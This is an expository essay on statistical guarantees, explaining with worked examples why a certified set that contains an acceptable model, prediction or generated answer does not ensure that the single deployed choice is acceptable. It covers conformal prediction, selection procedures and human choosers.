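# Why a guarantee that an acceptable model exists does not make the deployed model acceptable

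## What an existence guarantee says and what a deployed model needs

Many methods in statistics and machine learning return a set of answers with a guarantee attached. Conformal prediction produces a set of possible outcomes for one input. A version space holds every hypothesis that agrees with the training data, and a credal set holds the probability distributions consistent with partial knowledge. The guarantee is that the set contains the truth, or at least one acceptable answer, with a stated probability or under a stated assumption. But a deployed system shows one behaviour, so something has to turn the set into a single choice, and the guarantee may have no bearing on whether that choice is good.

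*Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (Painsky, 2025) considers several learning algorithms compared on a benchmark of many datasets. Each algorithm has a fixed probability of coming first on a future dataset, and the best algorithm is the one with the highest probability. Painsky's procedure counts the wins and returns a subset that contains the best algorithm with probability at least $1-\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the subset has six members, an engineer can be 95% confident that the best algorithm is among the six, but still has to choose one to deploy.

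### Three claims about one set

Let $F$ be the class of models under consideration and $A$ the acceptable set, meaning the models in $F$ that meet the stated safety or quality criterion. A method looks at data and returns a certified set $C$, also drawn from $F$. A selection rule then takes $C$, perhaps with further data, and returns one member $\hat f$, the deployed model. The rule can be a training run, a vote, a score or a person's judgement. There are three different things one might want to know:

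- Existence: at least one member of $C$ is in $A$.
- Deployment: $\hat f$ is in $A$.
- Universality: every member of $C$ is in $A$.

Provided that $C$ is not empty and the rule picks from inside it, universality implies deployment and deployment implies existence. Neither implication runs backwards. The probabilities fall into the same order:

$$P(C \subseteq A) \;\le\; P(\hat f \in A) \;\le\; P(C \cap A \ne \varnothing).$$

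An existence guarantee sets a lower bound on the largest of the three numbers. The middle number can still fall below that bound, whereas a lower bound on the smallest number would also apply to the middle one.

A set that contains all the good models can also contain bad ones. *Throwing Vines at the Wall* (2025) uses model confidence sets, a tool from a 2011 paper by Hansen and colleagues. The usual version contains any given optimal model with high probability, and a stricter version contains all of them at once with high probability. If only the optimal models count as acceptable, the stricter set contains every acceptable model ($A \subseteq C$), but universality would require every model in the set to be acceptable. The paper warns that the stricter version may produce needlessly large sets with many suboptimal models.

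Some guarantees cover every model in a set. Rohde and Dümbgen (2008), in *Adaptive Confidence Sets for the Optimal Approximating Model*, prove one for $n$ noisy numbers with unknown means and noise variance $\sigma^2$. Candidate $k$ keeps the first $k$ numbers and replaces the rest with zero, and its risk is its expected squared error. Their confidence region contains all the lowest-risk candidates with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For large $n$, the worst risk in the region exceeds the lowest risk $R_{\min}$ by at most about $4\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{\sigma^2 \log n \cdot R_{\min}}$, plus a remainder of order $\sigma^2 \log n$. Every member is therefore nearly as good as the best when $R_{\min}$ is much larger than $\sigma^2 \log n$. To bring the main term down to 7% of $R_{\min}$, $R_{\min}$ must be 10,000 times $\sigma^2 \log n$. Since $R_{\min}$ never exceeds $n\sigma^2$, this requires more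 than 100,000 observations.

A guarantee can also cover the deployed model directly. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) surveys seventy years of procedures that sample several alternatives, pick one, and guarantee that it is the best with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The guarantee fails when two alternatives are nearly tied, because a limited sample cannot distinguish them. In 1954, Bechhofer addressed this problem with an indifference zone. The user sets the smallest difference worth detecting, and the guarantee applies only when the best alternative leads by at least that much. A method that returns a subset needs no such zone, since it can keep both of the tied alternatives. This is much of the appeal of existence guarantees, but whoever picks one alternative from the subset still has to make the hard comparison.

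### Coverage times selection accuracy

The deployed model can be acceptable only if $C$ has an acceptable member to offer, so the definition of conditional probability gives

$$P(\hat f \in A) \;=\; P(C \cap A \ne \varnothing)\;\times\; P(\hat f \in A \mid C \cap A \ne \varnothing).$$

The first factor is coverage and the second is selection accuracy. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, states the same identity for a language model that generates several candidate answers and returns one, and notes that it holds whether or not the candidates are independent. The identity requires the selector to return one of the candidates. A selector that can write a new answer might succeed even when every candidate is wrong, and the product does not count that case.

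A certified set of 20 models with a 95% existence guarantee could contain exactly one acceptable model when the guarantee holds, and it contains none when the guarantee fails.

| How the model is chosen | Selection accuracy | Deployed model acceptable, coverage 95% | Same, coverage 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 5% | 4.75% | about 5% |
| By a selector that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 76% | about 80% |
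| By a rule nobody has studied | unknown | at least 0% | at least 0% |

The last column shows that cutting the existence guarantee's failure rate by a factor of fifty raises the chance that a random pick is acceptable by only a quarter of a percentage point. To deploy an acceptable model 90% of the time at 95% coverage, the selector has to choose an acceptable model in nearly 95% of the cases where one is available. The existence guarantee provides no evidence about how often the selector does so.

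The zero in the bottom row matters because many selection rules optimise something, and optimisation can favour bad models even when nobody intends to pick them. In *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) study an optimiser that must respect a constraint known only through a learned approximation. They add a safety margin to the approximation, sized to cover the error at a stated share of random points. For any coverage level and any $p$ between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which the margin has exactly the stated coverage but the point the optimiser returns violates the true constraint with probability $p$.

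In their construction, decisions are points $(u,v)$ in the unit square. The true constraint is $u+v \le 1$, while the learned one is $v \le 1$ and ignores $u$. A margin of 0.9 tightens the learned constraint to $v \le 0.1$. This accepts a thin strip, 95% of which is feasible. The infeasible part is a small triangle at the right-hand end. Every objective in the example rewards a high $v$, which moves the optimiser to the top edge of the strip, and a preference about $u$ then moves it to one corner. Only the left corner is feasible, so the failure rate is the share of objectives that prefer the right. The choice can therefore fail every time even though nearly all of the set is acceptable, which is a far stronger premise than existence. The effect also appeared in experiments by Thind and colleagues, where a margin that covered about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions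 the optimiser returned.

Knowing more about the certified set strengthens the worst-case guarantee for the deployed model. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) considers a router that sends each prompt to one of several models. The router's choice can affect coverage only on prompts where some models meet the reliability threshold and others miss it. Similarly, any rule for selecting a model from a certified set succeeds if every member is acceptable and fails if none is, so the quality of the rule matters only when the set is mixed. The paper also derives a break-even point for routing. If the models differ in whether they meet the threshold on 10% of prompts, and a perfect router would beat the best single model by 4 percentage points, a real router beats that model only if it chooses wrongly on fewer than 40% of those prompts.

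Emadi points out that applying the identity to a mixture of tasks requires multiplying coverage by selection accuracy for each task and then averaging the products; multiplying the two averages is generally wrong. Suppose half the tasks have coverage 1 and selection accuracy 0.1, and the other half have coverage 0.2 and selection accuracy 0.9. The product of the averages is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, but the true figure is 14%. If the two selection accuracies were swapped, it would be 46%. Multiplying the averages overestimates the system's performance when selection accuracy tends to be lower on tasks with higher coverage, and underestimates it when selection accuracy tends to be higher on those tasks.

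### What a larger set does

Adding a model to $C$ can only make the existence claim easier to satisfy and the universal claim harder. If $F$ contains any acceptable model, setting $C = F$ satisfies the existence claim with certainty but conveys nothing new. Painsky makes this point about the full collection of algorithms and therefore looks for the smallest subset that keeps the guarantee. His large-sample rule keeps every algorithm whose share of wins is within $2z_{\delta/2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ of the leader's share $\hat p$, where $n$ is the number of datasets and $z_{\delta/2}$ is the usual normal cut-off. If the leader won 30 of 100 datasets, a 95% guarantee keeps every algorithm with at least 13 wins, and a 99% guarantee keeps every algorithm with at least 7. A higher confidence level therefore leaves the engineer with at least as many algorithms to choose from, and usually more.

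Document screening has the same degenerate solution, since a filter that passes every document to the reviewers misses nothing. To avoid it, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, minimise the reviewers' workload subject to a certified bound on what the filter misses. They also prove that labels on documents that pass the filter cannot give any useful bound on the misses, so auditors have to sample the rejected documents. Such an audit labels only documents that a later chooser will never see, so testing how well the chooser selects requires separate labels.

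The effect of a larger $C$ on the deployed model depends on whether selection accuracy falls. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) plots an example in which each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.1 and the selector finds a correct attempt, if there is one, with probability 0.88. Twenty attempts give coverage of 88% and delivered accuracy of 77%. Fifty attempts raise coverage above 99%, but delivered accuracy cannot exceed 88% however many attempts are made. This assumes that the selector works equally well with any number of candidates, and the paper notes that added distractors can displace a correct answer. A smaller set with a better selector may work better. Emadi gives an example with a fixed budget, where using a stronger selector leaves room for fewer candidates. Ten candidates and a weaker selector reach 89% coverage and return a correct answer 58% of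 the time, while six candidates and a stronger selector reach 74% coverage and return a correct answer 70% of the time.

*High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) works out, for one statistical problem, how long a list must be to contain a good answer and how much trusted data is needed to pick one out. A fraction $\alpha$ of the data, possibly well under half, comes from a bell-shaped distribution with an unknown mean, and the rest can be anything, including points planted by an adversary. No method can reliably identify the mean from such data, but a method can output a list with at least one entry near it. Similarly, a list decoder in coding theory returns several possible messages where a unique decoder returns only one, and *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) draws the same parallel for prediction sets. To bring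 the best entry within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true mean, the list needs about $L = \exp(\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2)$ entries, up to a constant in the exponent, and the 2025 paper proves that substantially shorter lists are not enough. Picking a good entry then takes a separate sample of trusted data, of order $\log L/\varepsilon^2$ points. Squaring the length of the list therefore only doubles the trusted data required, but that data has to come from a source other than the list.

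### Candidates to pick from and hypotheses to test against

So far the members of $C$ have been things one could deploy. Other certified sets contain hypotheses about the world, and one can act without narrowing these down to a single hypothesis.

*Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) studies a problem with both kinds of set. A decision-maker compares several alternatives whose performance depends on an uncertain probability distribution, and an "ambiguity set" lists the distributions that might be the right one. Each alternative's score is its mean performance under the listed distribution that is worst for it. The decision-maker has to pick an alternative because one will be put into use. Identifying the worst distribution is not a goal, since the ambiguity set serves only to evaluate the alternatives.

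A guarantee about a set of hypotheses can carry over in full to the chosen action. Suppose $C$ contains the true state of the world with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the rule always finds an action that would be acceptable under every hypothesis in $C$. The action is then acceptable whenever $C$ contains the truth, so it is acceptable with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound does not depend on selection accuracy. It holds even though the rule sees $C$ before choosing the action, because the action must be acceptable under every hypothesis in $C$.

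The same set of models can be used to pick one model or to make decisions with all of them. Suppose twenty models estimate how much weight a bridge can carry, with a 95% guarantee that one of them is right. An engineer who installs one model and relies on it is in the situation shown in the table above, with a 4.75% chance of having the right one if the pick is random. An engineer who keeps all twenty and admits only lorries lighter than the lowest estimate is safe with probability at least 95%. But the lowest estimate may be too low for any useful lorry, and adding models can lower it but never raise it, so making $C$ as large as possible doesn't help here either.

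### When any choice will do

A set of candidates $C$ needs no careful selection when its members are so alike that it does not matter which one is deployed. Suppose a model is acceptable if it is within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the true function $f^*$, under a suitable distance. Let the diameter of $C$ be the largest distance between any two members. If $f^*$ is in $C$ and the diameter is at most $\varepsilon$, then every member is acceptable. If we know only that $C$ contains some model within $\varepsilon_0$ of $f^*$, the triangle inequality guarantees that every member's distance from $f^*$ is at most $\varepsilon_0$ plus the diameter.

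*Diameter-Based Active Learning* (Tosh and Dasgupta, 2017) applies this idea to classifiers, defining the distance between two classifiers as the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. The number of surviving candidates is irrelevant. At a 1% tolerance, a million classifiers are harmless if every pair disagrees on at most 1% of inputs, but two that disagree on 30% are not. The average distance between members is a less reliable guide than the maximum. Suppose 999 of 1,000 equally weighted classifiers are identical and the true one differs from them on 30% of inputs. The average distance between two random draws is then only about 0.0006, but almost every pick is wrong on 30% of inputs. Tosh and Dasgupta therefore use a stricter bound on the average distance. If it is at most $\varepsilon$ times the weight of the true classifier, a random pick has expected error at most $\varepsilon$.

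A chooser who can find the middle of the set does better. The radius of $C$ is the radius of the smallest ball that contains it. That ball's centre, called the Chebyshev centre, is within one radius of every member, including the truth. DeVore, Petrova and Wojtaszczyk (2016), in *Data Assimilation and Sampling in Banach spaces*, recall that the radius is between half the diameter and the full diameter. They also give a short proof that choosing an arbitrary member instead of the centre at most doubles the error bound. If a ball of radius $r$ contains the set, the chosen member and the truth are each within $r$ of the ball's centre, so they are at most $2r$ apart.

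*Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) gives an example in which an unknown function on a circle of length 1 has slope at most 1 everywhere and known values at $n$ evenly spaced points. The functions that fit lie between an upper and a lower zigzag, and the centre is the average of the two. With $n = 10$, the centre is never off by more than 0.05, while an arbitrary function that fits the same data can be off by 0.1.

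Finding the centre is computationally intractable in general, as DeVore and colleagues note, and the centre may not belong to $C$. If $C$ consists of the numbers 0 and 1, the centre is 0.5, with a worst error of 0.5. If the choice must come from $C$, the worst error is 1, the full diameter. The choice of distance also matters. A diameter of 1% in the sense of Tosh and Dasgupta allows two classifiers to disagree on one input in a hundred, and if those are the inputs where mistakes kill people, a safety criterion should not treat the set as small.

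A small diameter is also no evidence that the set contains the truth. A set with one member has diameter zero, but that member can be wrong. *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models* (2026), which filters a list of candidate physical laws down to those that fit the data, cautions that "a singleton can be wrong". It adds that the original procedure's coverage need not carry over to the runs that end with a single candidate. Suppose a procedure has 90% coverage and narrows the field to one candidate in 20% of runs. All of its failures could fall in those runs. A team that deploys only when a single candidate is left would then deploy the wrong one half the time, even though the 90% guarantee is still true.

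## Conformal sets and bands, and the curve that is used

Conformal prediction builds its sets from a model's errors on past cases. The most common version is split conformal prediction, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It works with any model, assumes very little about the data, and has a guarantee that holds even for small samples. But people usually deploy the curve in the middle of the set, or another curve they pick from it.

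### Building the band

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the procedure in four steps for a model that predicts a number:

1. Split the data in two and fit a model $\hat f$ to the first part.
2. For each of the $m$ cases in the second part, the calibration set, compute the residual $|Y-\hat f(X)|$, which is the distance between the outcome and the prediction.
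3. Sort the residuals and take the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(m+1)\rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the user will accept. Call it $\hat q$.
4. For a new input $X$, return the interval $C(X) = \hat f(X) \pm \hat q$.

The coverage guarantee is

$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

Suppose there are 99 calibration residuals and the user accepts 10% error. The band's half-width is the 90th smallest residual, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that residual is 4 units, the band is the prediction plus or minus 4 units.

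The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution satisfy this assumption. If there are no ties, the new residual is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 residuals. It is no larger than $\hat q$ in the first 90 places, so the band contains the new outcome with probability 90%. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required position is past the end of the list, so the band must be infinitely wide.

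The same method applies to classifiers, with a different score. A common score is one minus the model's probability for a label, and the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

This argument doesn't assume that the model is good. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, coverage holds even when the model fits the data extremely badly, although the band is then wide.

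### The curve in the middle

Steps 2 to 4 do not change $\hat f$, so its predictions stay the same. Calibration measures the model's errors without reducing them.

Suppose the model predicts the right dose of a drug, and a dose is safe only within 1.5 units of the right one. The band of plus or minus 4 units contains the right dose for 90% of patients. This is an existence guarantee, and it does not show that the doses on the central curve are safe. The model's dose might be between 2 and 4 units too high for 90 of the 99 calibration patients, and more than 4 units too high for the other nine. The 90th smallest residual could still be 4, and the band would have its full coverage, even though none of those doses would be safe. Choosing a dose from the edge of the band can be even worse, since the right dose may be at the opposite edge, 8 units away.

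Comparing the same residuals with the tolerance does give evidence about the central curve. If 60 of the 99 are at most 1.5 units, the central prediction is probably safe for about 60% of patients, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. This is an ordinary test on held-out data and does not depend on the band. The band itself provides assurance about the central dose only if $\hat q$ is 1.5 or less.

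### Outcomes and the true function

The example assumed that the data record the right dose for each patient. More often they record a noisy outcome, and the band is designed to cover the next such outcome rather than the true function, which is the average outcome at each input.

Two different models can produce bands of the same width. In one case, the central curve is exactly right and the outcomes scatter around it. In the other, the outcomes have no scatter and the curve is 4 units too high everywhere. Both give a band of plus or minus 4, so a user cannot tell from the width how much of the error comes from the model.

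A band can also miss the true function at every input. Suppose 95% of an insurer's customers claim nothing in a year and 5% claim £1,000, whatever their age or address. A model that always predicts zero will usually have a 90th smallest residual of zero. The band is then the single value zero, which is correct for 95% of customers, but the true average claim is £50. An insurer that priced its policies from this band would not collect enough to pay its claims, even though the coverage guarantee holds.

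Angelopoulos and colleagues treat intervals for the true function as a separate problem. If inputs vary continuously, such intervals cannot shrink to zero width without further assumptions, however much data there is.

### What the 90% is an average of

The guarantee is "marginal", meaning that it averages over inputs. It still holds if the band contains the true value for nine tenths of patients and misses it for the other tenth, who could be all the patients with kidney disease.

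A doctor would prefer conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for patients exactly like the one being treated. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution, and that applied papers sometimes call split conformal prediction "personalized" anyway. A method can guarantee coverage within each of several groups chosen in advance, but each group needs enough calibration data of its own.

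In practice, coverage may be much more even than the worst case allows. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) grouped 25,000 photographs by the size of their prediction sets. The coverage target was 95%, and coverage in the reported groups ranged from 94.6% to 97.8%. Coverage could still be poor in a group defined by what the photographs show.

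The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets a team might have collected, but a real team has only one. With 99 residuals and no ties, a band's true coverage has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets. About 6% of calibration sets give a band that covers less than 85% of new cases. A large calibration set makes a big shortfall very unlikely, according to a 2012 result by Vovk cited in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022). But more calibration data does not help the patients with kidney disease unless someone also changes the method.

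### One input and the whole curve

A deployed function is used at many inputs. If a band covers each of 20 independent outcomes with probability 0.95, it covers all 20 with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. If the outcomes are dependent, this probability can be anywhere from 0, when there is always exactly one failure among the 20, to 0.95, when all the failures happen together.

Splitting the allowed error rate among the inputs gives simultaneous coverage, meaning coverage at all of them at once. An error rate of 0.25% at each of the 20 inputs guarantees 95% simultaneous coverage, however the outcomes depend on each other. But this requires at least 399 calibration cases, and with exactly 399 the half-width of the band is the largest residual in the set. The method doesn't work for a curve over a continuous range, which has infinitely many inputs, because a fixed total error rate can't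 give each of them a positive share.

A better method exists when the data are whole curves. Suppose 99 patients each have a record of the drug level in their blood over a day, and a model predicts each record. Each patient's score is the model's largest error at any time of day, and the band extends above and below the predicted curve by the 90th smallest score. The ranking argument applies to patients as it did to single outcomes, so the band contains the next patient's whole curve with probability at least 90%. The band does not make the predicted curve at its center more accurate.

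### "For every input" and "there is a function"

Even if the set has none of these defects and is certain to contain an acceptable output at every input, there may be no acceptable function to deploy.

Take two dosing formulas. Formula $f_1$ is safe for children and dangerous for adults, while $f_2$ is safe for adults and dangerous for children. The set $C(x)=\{f_1(x), f_2(x)\}$ contains a safe dose for every patient, but a hospital that installs either formula will harm half its patients. The two claims differ only in the order of their quantifiers:

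$$\forall x\;\exists f \in \{f_1,f_2\}:\ f(x)\text{ is acceptable}$$

$$\exists f \in \{f_1,f_2\}\;\forall x:\ f(x)\text{ is acceptable}$$

The second implies the first, but the first does not imply the second.

The hospital could fix this by using $f_1$ for children and $f_2$ for adults. More generally, if it may deploy any function, an acceptable one must exist, because a function can take an acceptable output from the set at each input. But to build that function, the hospital has to know which formula is right for which patients, and the set does not contain that information. With 20 groups of patients and one safe formula for each, there are $2^{20}$ ways to combine the two formulas, or just over a million, and only one is safe for everybody.

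The combined function may also lie outside the class of available models. Suppose the right dose is 10 units at age 20, 16 at age 40 and 10 at age 60, and the hospital's software accepts only straight-line formulas. A band of plus or minus 4 units around a constant prediction of 13 contains all three right doses. But the best straight line misses each of them by 3 units, so no straight line comes within 1.5 units of all three.

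### People who choose from the set

An organisation can show the set to a person and let them decide, instead of using the central prediction. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme cases, an expert who recognises the right label whenever the set contains it and a guesser who picks from the set at random. If coverage is 90% and every set has five labels, the expert is right 90% of the time and the guesser 18%. Someone who acts as the expert half the time and guesses otherwise is right 54% of the time. Where real people fall between these extremes is an empirical question.

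In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered randomised trial with 450 paid participants. Each did one of three tasks: name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, label the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classify a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of set, told participants what the coverage was, and let them answer outside the set.

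On every task, people who saw conformal sets were more accurate than people who saw the top three labels (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008), and they beat the unaided group by more. But accuracy could still be far below coverage. On the emotion task, the sets contained the right label 92% of the time, and people answered correctly 59% of the time. Some of those correct answers may have come from outside the set, so selection accuracy, the rate at which people chose the right label when the set contained it, was between 55% and 64%.

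The model's top label was right on 67% of the same kind of comments. It was also more accurate than the assisted participants at classifying names, though not at recognising objects. So on two of the three tasks, taking the model's top label would have been a better selection rule than letting people choose, and the coverage guarantee does not show this.

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a harder problem. Each of the 599 participants labelled 16 photographs and could search a list of 1,000 labels. Some photographs were ordinary, while others had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. The table shows the results for hard photographs alongside those for the emotion task.

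| Task | Average labels in set | Coverage | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a comment (Cresswell and colleagues) | 2.5 | 92% | 59% |
| Hard ordinary photographs, smaller sets (Zhang and colleagues) | 8 | 90% | 74% |
| Hard ordinary photographs, larger sets | 51 | 90% | 53% |
| Hard corrupted photographs, smaller sets | 30 | 90% | 45% |
| Hard corrupted photographs, larger sets | 91 | 90% | 51% |

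Coverage hardly changes while accuracy ranges from 45% to 74%. In the last row, people who saw no predictions did about as well, with 52% accuracy. On the ordinary photographs, the set contained the right label for 60% of the wrong answers given by people with conformal sets.

The easy corrupted photographs show how much accuracy people lose when they have to choose from a set. For every one of these images, the model's top label was right and the conformal set included the right answer. People who saw the single label were right 90% of the time, and people who saw the set were right 80%.

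People may choose worse from larger sets only because the photographs with larger sets are harder. To control for difficulty, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, showed each photograph with every set that their conformal procedure could produce for it. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, then compared sets of different sizes on photographs of similar difficulty. Except on easy photographs, people did worse with larger sets, even though every set in the comparison contained the right label.

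They also compared people who had to choose from the set with people who could answer "Other" and pick a different label. Those who had to choose from the set did better. The others found the right label when the set omitted it less often than they gave a wrong one when the set contained it. People who must choose from the set are certain to be wrong whenever it omits the right label, so their accuracy exactly equals coverage times selection accuracy.

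Coverage trades off against selection accuracy, so Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez try different error rates and look for the one at which people answer most accurately, instead of fixing coverage at 90% or 95% in advance. Their participants, like those in the photograph experiment by Zhang and colleagues, were members of the public labelling everyday objects, so the best rate for radiologists could be quite different.

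### Is there a right way to use a prediction set?

Hullman and colleagues argue that the difficulty is partly in the sets themselves. With calibrated probabilities, a decision-maker can weigh the possible outcomes and identify the action with the best expected result. A prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible, so the best way to use it is undefined.

Their example has three possible states, which could be diagnoses A, B and C, with prior probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Three doctors see the set {B, C} with a stated coverage of 95%. The first treats B and C as equally likely and tosses a coin. The second rescales the prior probabilities so that B and C total 95%, gets 63% for B, 32% for C and 5% for A, and chooses B. The third is cautious and looks for the treatment that would do least harm under either diagnosis. The second doctor has misread the guarantee,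 because 95% is an average over many patients and need not apply to this set.

A label in a conformal set may still be implausible to an expert. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with the labels that several experts gave to the same images of cervical cells, and found that the sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too.

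Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues had offered a reply a month earlier in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025). They agree that calibrated probabilities suit someone who wants the best average result. But they prove that someone who wants a result that is good enough with probability $1-\alpha$ needs only a well-designed prediction set. If this person knows only the marginal coverage, the best policy is the max-min rule, which takes the action whose worst result over the set is best. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) addresses the same question for expected loss, under the worst distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee.

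Hullman and colleagues accept that such caution may be reasonable in medicine. The reply defines a good use of the set, but only for some problems. In a labelling task where the right label scores 1 and any other scores 0, every label in a set of two or more has a worst score of 0, so the max-min rule cannot choose between them. Most participants in the experiments above faced this problem whenever their set had more than one label. The rule is more useful when some action is tolerable under every label, such as referring a patient to a specialist. For the dose band, if smaller errors are better, the rule picks the centre, where the error can be as large as 4 units, although the patient can tolerate only 1.5.

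## Sets of generated answers, and the answer that is returned

A conformal classifier can score every possible label and keep those that pass a threshold. A language model can produce too many texts to score, and many different texts may be acceptable answers to the same question. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, adapted the method by drawing answers from the model until they could guarantee that the set was likely to contain at least one acceptable answer.

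### Building the list

An "admission function" returns 1 if an answer is acceptable and 0 if it is not. Quach and colleagues used a different function for each of their three tasks. A generated chest X-ray report passed if a separate program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. A trivia answer had to match a reference answer, and a news summary had to share enough wording with one written by a person.

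The system then builds its list in a loop:

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its quality score is below a first threshold. The score in the experiments was the model's own probability for the text, adjusted for length.
3. Discard it if its similarity to an answer already on the list is above a second threshold.
4. Otherwise add it to the list. Stop if the list's confidence score has reached a third threshold, and go back to step 1 if it has not. The experiments allowed at most 20 draws.

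Quach and colleagues calibrate all three thresholds on prompts for which they can evaluate the admission function, because the probability $p$ that a draw is acceptable is unknown and varies from question to question. If $p$ were known and the draws were independent, the third threshold could be calculated directly. The chance that $k$ draws all fail would be $(1-p)^k$, so a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$ would take $\lceil \log \varepsilon / \log(1-p) \rceil$ draws. With $p = 0.3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, seven draws would be enough.

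They try many combinations of thresholds. For each combination they run the loop on the calibration prompts and count the lists with no acceptable answer. They approve the combination only if this count would be surprisingly low for a true failure rate above $\varepsilon$. Suppose there are 100 prompts and $\varepsilon$ is 10%. A combination with a true failure rate of 10% would produce four or fewer failures only 2.4% of the time, so four failures is good evidence that the rate is lower. Five failures would not pass a test at the 5% level. A correction for multiple testing keeps the chance of approving even one bad combination below $\delta$. The result is

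$$P\Big(P\big(\exists\, y \in C(X):\ A(y)=1 \,\big|\, \text{calibration data}\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $C(X)$ is the list for a new prompt $X$ and $A$ is the admission function. The inner probability is over new prompts and the outer one is over calibration sets, so $\delta$ covers the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

This procedure gives the thresholds a universal guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every approved combination meets the target, so a team can use any of them. Quach and colleagues choose the one that best balances short lists and few wasted draws. The answers on the list have only an existence guarantee, which, they write, "does not tell us much about individual responses".

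Quach and colleagues offer a partial remedy for long answers. They split the answers into sentences and calibrate a further threshold, so that with high probability every sentence that passes it is correct. A system could safely show all of these sentences, but they may omit the most important finding, and an empty selection also satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on how "correct" is defined. In the X-ray task, a sentence counted as correct if its word overlap with a sentence in the radiologist's report was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. "The heart is enlarged" and "The heart is not enlarged" have an overlap of about 0.89, so a sentence that contradicts the report can count as correct.

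### Questions the model cannot answer

If none of the model's draws is acceptable, no stopping rule or filter can put an acceptable answer on the list. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 draws for about 85% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark. A method limited to 25 draws therefore cannot guarantee a failure rate below about 15% unless it declines to answer some questions.

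Filtering raises this minimum because a filter sometimes discards a correct answer. On the same problems, Conformal Language Modeling found no valid thresholds for targets below 20%, and found them every time only for targets of 25% or more. If no combination of thresholds passes the test, the method returns no lists for any problem; otherwise, it abstains on none.

Shahrokhi and colleagues propose a simpler method, Generative Prediction Sets, which calibrates only the number of draws. For each calibration prompt, they count how many draws the model needs to produce its first acceptable answer. If 25 draws all fail, they record 26. A small predictor estimates this count from the prompt, and conformal calibration adds a margin so the resulting limit is at least as high as the true count with probability $1-\alpha$. When the limit is that high, the list contains an acceptable answer. If the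 limit for a new prompt is above 25, the system abstains on that prompt and can still answer others.

The guarantee counts an abstention as a success because abstaining is formally treated as returning the set of all possible texts, which contains an acceptable one. Suppose the guarantee is 90% and the system abstains on 20 out of 100 prompts. The system then meets the guarantee if 70 of the 80 lists it returns contain an acceptable answer, so the coverage of the lists that users see could be as low as 87.5%.

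### From a list to one answer

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, object that a user who receives such a list still has to find the acceptable answer. Their method certifies individual outputs instead. One reply is that a short list suits work that an expert will review anyway. A radiologist with the X-ray and three draft reports may see at once which draft is right, and correcting a draft may be faster than writing a report.

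This reply assumes that the expert recognises the right draft. In the labelling experiments described above, the participants, who were not experts, often chose a wrong label even when the set contained the right one. Quach and colleagues measured failure rates, list lengths and wasted draws, but did not test how well radiologists choose from the lists.

Another response is to calibrate the single answer that the system returns. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework that guarantees a minimum average score for an output, which can be a set, a sequence or one answer. In the single-answer version, the system generates candidates in order and returns the first whose confidence score passes a calibrated threshold.

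One test used prompts that make an image generator reproduce pictures from its training data. A language model changed more and more words of each prompt, and the system returned the first image that seemed not to be a copy. Ten people judged each image. The guarantee is that, on average, at least a chosen share of the judges will consider the returned image not to be a copy.

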